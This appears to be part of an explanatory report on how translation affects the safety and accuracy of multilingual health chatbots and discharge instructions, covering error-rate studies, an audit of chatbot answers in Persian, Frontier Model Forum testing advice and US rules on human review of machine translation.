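| Assamese | 45 | 3 | 3 |

The three missed emergencies in Assamese could be due to chance. If language made no difference, three flips would all go the same way a quarter of the time. The test is too small to show whether language made a difference.

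Of the service's 263 decisions to send someone for care, 160 came from a second check that runs after the model has written its answer. The first check therefore caught at most 103 of the 270 cases that needed care. A third of the test messages were already in English, so translation may not be the cause. But a developer who relied on a single check of the translated message would have missed most of these cases.

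The researchers also examined 781 questions from real users. The service sent one of its prepared messages in 17 cases, and experts agreed with 15 of those decisions, including all four emergencies. The other two were over-refusals. The experts reviewed only those 17 cases, so their review can't show how many emergencies the service missed among the other 764.

Honesty was hard to measure. An early version of the judge model agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time, partly because it gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. A developer who relied on that judge might have removed the caution that an honest medical answer needs.

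### Hospital discharge instructions

Hospital researchers have measured translation errors in more detail than chatbot operators have. Patients go home with written instructions about medicines, warning signs and follow-up care. Machine-translating these instructions is similar to translating a chatbot's output, because in both cases software turns English advice into the reader's language, and the reader often can't check the original.

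For *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), Martos, Fields and colleagues took 34 instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families and divided them into 148 sections. Microsoft's Azure AI Translator and professional translators each translated the sections into four languages. Other translators then rated the translations without knowing which were the machine's. They classed an error as clinically important if it could harm the patient or impair or delay care.

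| Language | Sections with such an error, machine | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, machine | Whole instructions, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The machine translation of one asthma plan left out the instruction to take rescue medicine. Elsewhere, a nasogastric tube, which carries food to the stomach, became a "test tube", and a warning about changes in sensation after surgery became a warning about "changes in poetry".

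Professional translators also made important errors, so a fair test compares machine translation with their work. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 points on a 5-point scale in advance. In Spanish, machine translation met this margin for completeness and severity of errors. It narrowly failed on meaning, where the confidence interval reached exactly 0.20, and clearly failed on fluency. In the other three languages, it failed on every measure.

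Other studies find a similar pattern with other translators. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation*, had GPT-4o translate 20 texts into six languages. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated its Armenian translations 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for professional ones. Its Somali translations were also poor, while its Spanish and Bengali were about as good as the professional versions. *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a small pilot study, found Claude Sonnet's Spanish clinically acceptable, with one text flagged because vocabulary differs between regions.

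Reported error rates for a single language can vary widely. The review *Beyond translation* cites work by Kong and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate translated more than 90% of sentences into Chinese without an error that could affect understanding. Martos and colleagues found important errors in 52% of Chinese sections. Part of the difference comes from counting sections instead of sentences. If one sentence in ten contains an error, about a third of four-sentence sections will contain at least one (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). The texts, translators and definitions of an error also differed.

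Vietnamese results conflict too. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested four short texts with three tools from September 2024. The single reviewer for Vietnamese found no potentially harmful translations. Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot each produced potentially harmful translations of two of the four Albanian texts and one of the four Portuguese texts, while ChatGPT-4 produced none. With only four texts per language, finding no harmful translations is weak evidence that a tool is safe.

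These studies measure errors that reviewers thought could cause harm, not actual harm. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, criticises evaluations for judging the text while neglecting whether patients understand it and act on it correctly.

### From discharge instructions to chatbot answers

The differences between languages probably carry over to chatbots, since the instructions and chatbots depend on the same kinds of translator. Length probably matters for chatbots too. In Spanish, 7% of sections had an important error, but 24% of whole instructions did, because a longer text has more room for errors. If a chatbot puts one vital warning in a page of advice, the warning is harder to notice and the reader is more likely to meet an error elsewhere on the page.

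The percentages don't apply to chatbot replies. A chatbot can write short, plain sentences, whereas doctors use abbreviations and technical terms that are hard to translate. The Somali figure of 92% doesn't mean that a translator would spoil 92% of refusals, because a refusal to forge a letter contains no drug names. Many of the tools also date from 2024, and newer ones may make fewer errors.

In other respects a chatbot is riskier than translated discharge instructions. A doctor examines the patient before writing the instructions, but a chatbot may receive only a machine-translated description of the problem. If the translator changes a symptom, the model can give accurate advice about the wrong illness. A family in hospital can ask a nurse about a strange sentence before leaving, but a farmer alone with her phone has to notice the mistake herself.

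Input translation can also make a truthful account seem inconsistent, which matters in asylum cases because officials may look for inconsistencies between an applicant's statements. The Swahili "alinipiga" can mean "he hit me" or "she hit me", so two translations of the same account could describe a male attacker and then a female one. Similarly, a model that reads a long conversation through a translator could treat the user's statements as contradictory. Emergency alerts are closer to output translation. Their readers may have to act at once, whereas a chatbot's user can ask a follow-up question if she suspects that something is wrong.

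In University of Maryland research on English-to-Chinese translation in San Francisco emergency rooms, neither a program that monitored translation quality nor more manual methods fully overcame the errors, though combining them looked promising (Medical Xpress, 2024). Some people translate without the hospital's involvement. *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, based on interviews with 20 Spanish-speaking caregivers, found that they ran medical notes through translation software or asked relatives, including children, to translate. Hospital checks would not cover those translations, just as a chatbot's developer can't check the output of a browser that translates its replies.

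### Four chatbots in Persian

Audits of consumer chatbots usually test direct use. *Lost in Translation: How AI Chatbots Fail Persian Speakers on Antisemitism* (2026) is an audit by the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. In March 2026, researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the same questions in English and Persian about antisemitism and the war between the United States, Israel and Iran that had begun on 28 February. The ADL wrote the questions with an imagined user in mind, one who had already encountered conspiracy theories.

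The ADL concluded that all four were less willing to identify and reject antisemitism in Persian. When asked in English whether Donald Trump was acting as a "puppet for the Jews", Grok said there was no credible evidence. In Persian, it said he was not a puppet "in the strictest sense", which leaves room for the claim to be partly true. In English, Gemini called "Jewlike" an antisemitic trope and in one case refused to answer. In Persian, it mostly treated the question as one about national interests.

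The English and Persian answers also differed on facts. Some Persian answers discussed the war as a future possibility weeks after it had started. The researchers collected nearly 300 links from ChatGPT's English answers and none from its Persian ones. The ADL doesn't know why the Persian answers were so often out of date. The chatbot may have searched the web less often in Persian, in which case the fault lies partly in the product around the model.

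The audit's numbers don't add up. The ADL describes eight questions, asked ten times in each of two languages on four platforms:

8 × 10 × 2 × 4 = 640 responses

Yet both the report and the press release, ADL's *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), give a total of 800. Ten questions would produce that total, and one of the report's tables mentions a "Prompt 10", so the description may be out of date.

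A bigger weakness is that Gemini translated the Persian answers into English before the researchers analysed them. A native speaker reviewed only a random sample of 20, plus some key answers. If Gemini softened a firm rejection, the ADL could have blamed the chatbot for the translator's wording. Translation errors are less likely to explain the missing links or the chatbots' lack of information about the war. The analysis is also qualitative and gives no failure rate for each model, so it can't show how large the gap is.

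The audit also compares value judgments. The ADL applied what it calls a Western framework for identifying antisemitism, although Persian speakers reviewed the questions and findings. It notes that the Persian word for "Jewlike" is a common insult that speakers may use without thinking about its origin. A supporter of local variation could argue about how much comment the word requires, but whether a war has started is a question of fact.

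Persian speakers who first translated their questions into English might have received the more current answers. However, the model could have rejected the slur "Jewlike" only if the translator had preserved it instead of replacing it with a word such as "greedy".

### What live services leave unknown

A live service provides messages that researchers would not think to write, and its translation errors come from the translator that people depend on. It usually lacks a matched English condition, though. The logs might contain a farmer's question in Swahili, but not the answer the model would have given if she had asked it in good English, so researchers can't count how often translation changed the model's response.

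Researchers can check a translated discharge instruction against the doctor's text, but they often don't know the right answer to a question someone asks a chatbot. When a woman describes a headache to a maternal health chatbot, for example, the correct level of urgency may depend on symptoms she never mentioned.

An operator could create the missing comparison by having bilingual staff write English versions of a sample of real messages, with the users' consent. The model would answer both the staff's English version and the service's own machine translation, and native readers would judge the final answers. Testing refusals would take an extra step because harmful requests are rare. If one message in 1,000 is harmful, the operator would need half a million messages to find 500. Adding test requests to the real ones would be quicker, provided local speakers write them the way people write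 to the service.

### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum concerns chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but much of its advice also applies to ordinary refusals. It recommends that developers test the model separately from the finished product, since a failure could come from either the model or the safety filters around it. It advises against relying only on machine-translated English benchmarks or on judge models that nobody has validated in the language being tested. It also recommends reporting results by language and type of harm instead of combining them into one score.

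The evidence strongly supports validating judge models in each language, since the model that agreed best with people in English was not the best in Korean. There is also a good case for tests written originally in each language, but they can't replace translated tests because they have no English version to compare against.

The Forum suggests full testing for a few priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. This is practical, but models can be least safe in the languages that would get the least testing. The brief partly allows for this by recommending jailbreak tests in more languages, because an attacker can choose any language.

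The brief doesn't discuss services that put a translator between the user and the model. Its advice to test the product separately would cover these services if developers counted the translator as part of the product. It does mention translators as a security risk, because sending dangerous test questions to an outside translation service could leak them. The same concern applies to back-translating a model's harmful answers.

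### Human review in US health care

US health care has a more specific rule. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The rule applies to hospitals, insurers and others that the 2024 regulations cover. About 28.5 million people in the United States have limited English, according to KFF's *Overview of Health Coverage and Care for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026).

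The human review requirement was still in force on 20 July 2026, and the other changes reported that year concern different rules. According to LeadingAge, an association of providers of services for older people, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 regulations on gender identity, and the health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce them. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a separate rule from that year, under which the department no longer treats a policy as discriminatory solely because of its unequal effects. This rule does not change the wording on human review, but it could make other language barriers harder to challenge.

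The department justified the requirement by saying that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for use in health care, as Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’* reports. The later results for Somali and Armenian support that caution, but the Spanish results don't fit such a sweeping conclusion. Slator's *Why Medical AI Translation Validation Should be Different* describes a proposal to monitor machine translation continuously in languages where it has a good record, such as Spanish, and to test it independently before use in under-represented languages. That fits the evidence better than one standard for all languages, as long as someone does the monitoring.

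Human review improves machine translations and can be quicker than translating from scratch. In Brewster and colleagues' study, evaluators preferred GPT-4o translations edited by professionals to translations done entirely by professionals, by 46.5% to 28.4%. Editing took an average of 7.1 minutes per text, and a full translation took 16.8.

Even 7.1 minutes of editing per text is too long for a chatbot. The texts averaged only 75 words, and a service that sent 1,000 answers of that length a day would need about 118 hours of daily editing. The farm services reply within eight seconds. A law firm's summary, McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, says HHS wants critical documents reviewed "as soon as practicable". That may work for a leaflet, but a chatbot user could take the wrong dose before the correction arrives.

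Too strict a rule also has a drawback, because the alternative to an unchecked translation is often no translation. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in that language.

It's also unclear how the rule applies to a chatbot that writes Somali directly. Mondaq, a legal news site, notes that the regulations don't clearly include or exclude some uses of AI. If "machine translation" covers only text translated from another language, a hospital would need human review for an English answer machine-translated into Somali, but perhaps not for one a model wrote in Somali. Nothing in the evidence suggests that the answer written directly in Somali would be safer.

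A service can still have a qualified translator check its most important sentences in advance. These could be a fixed set of refusals, emergency instructions and helpline numbers for each country, which the software could insert without translating them again. The Indian maternal health service already uses expert-written messages for dangerous symptoms, and it needed them for only 17 of the 781 real questions in the sample.
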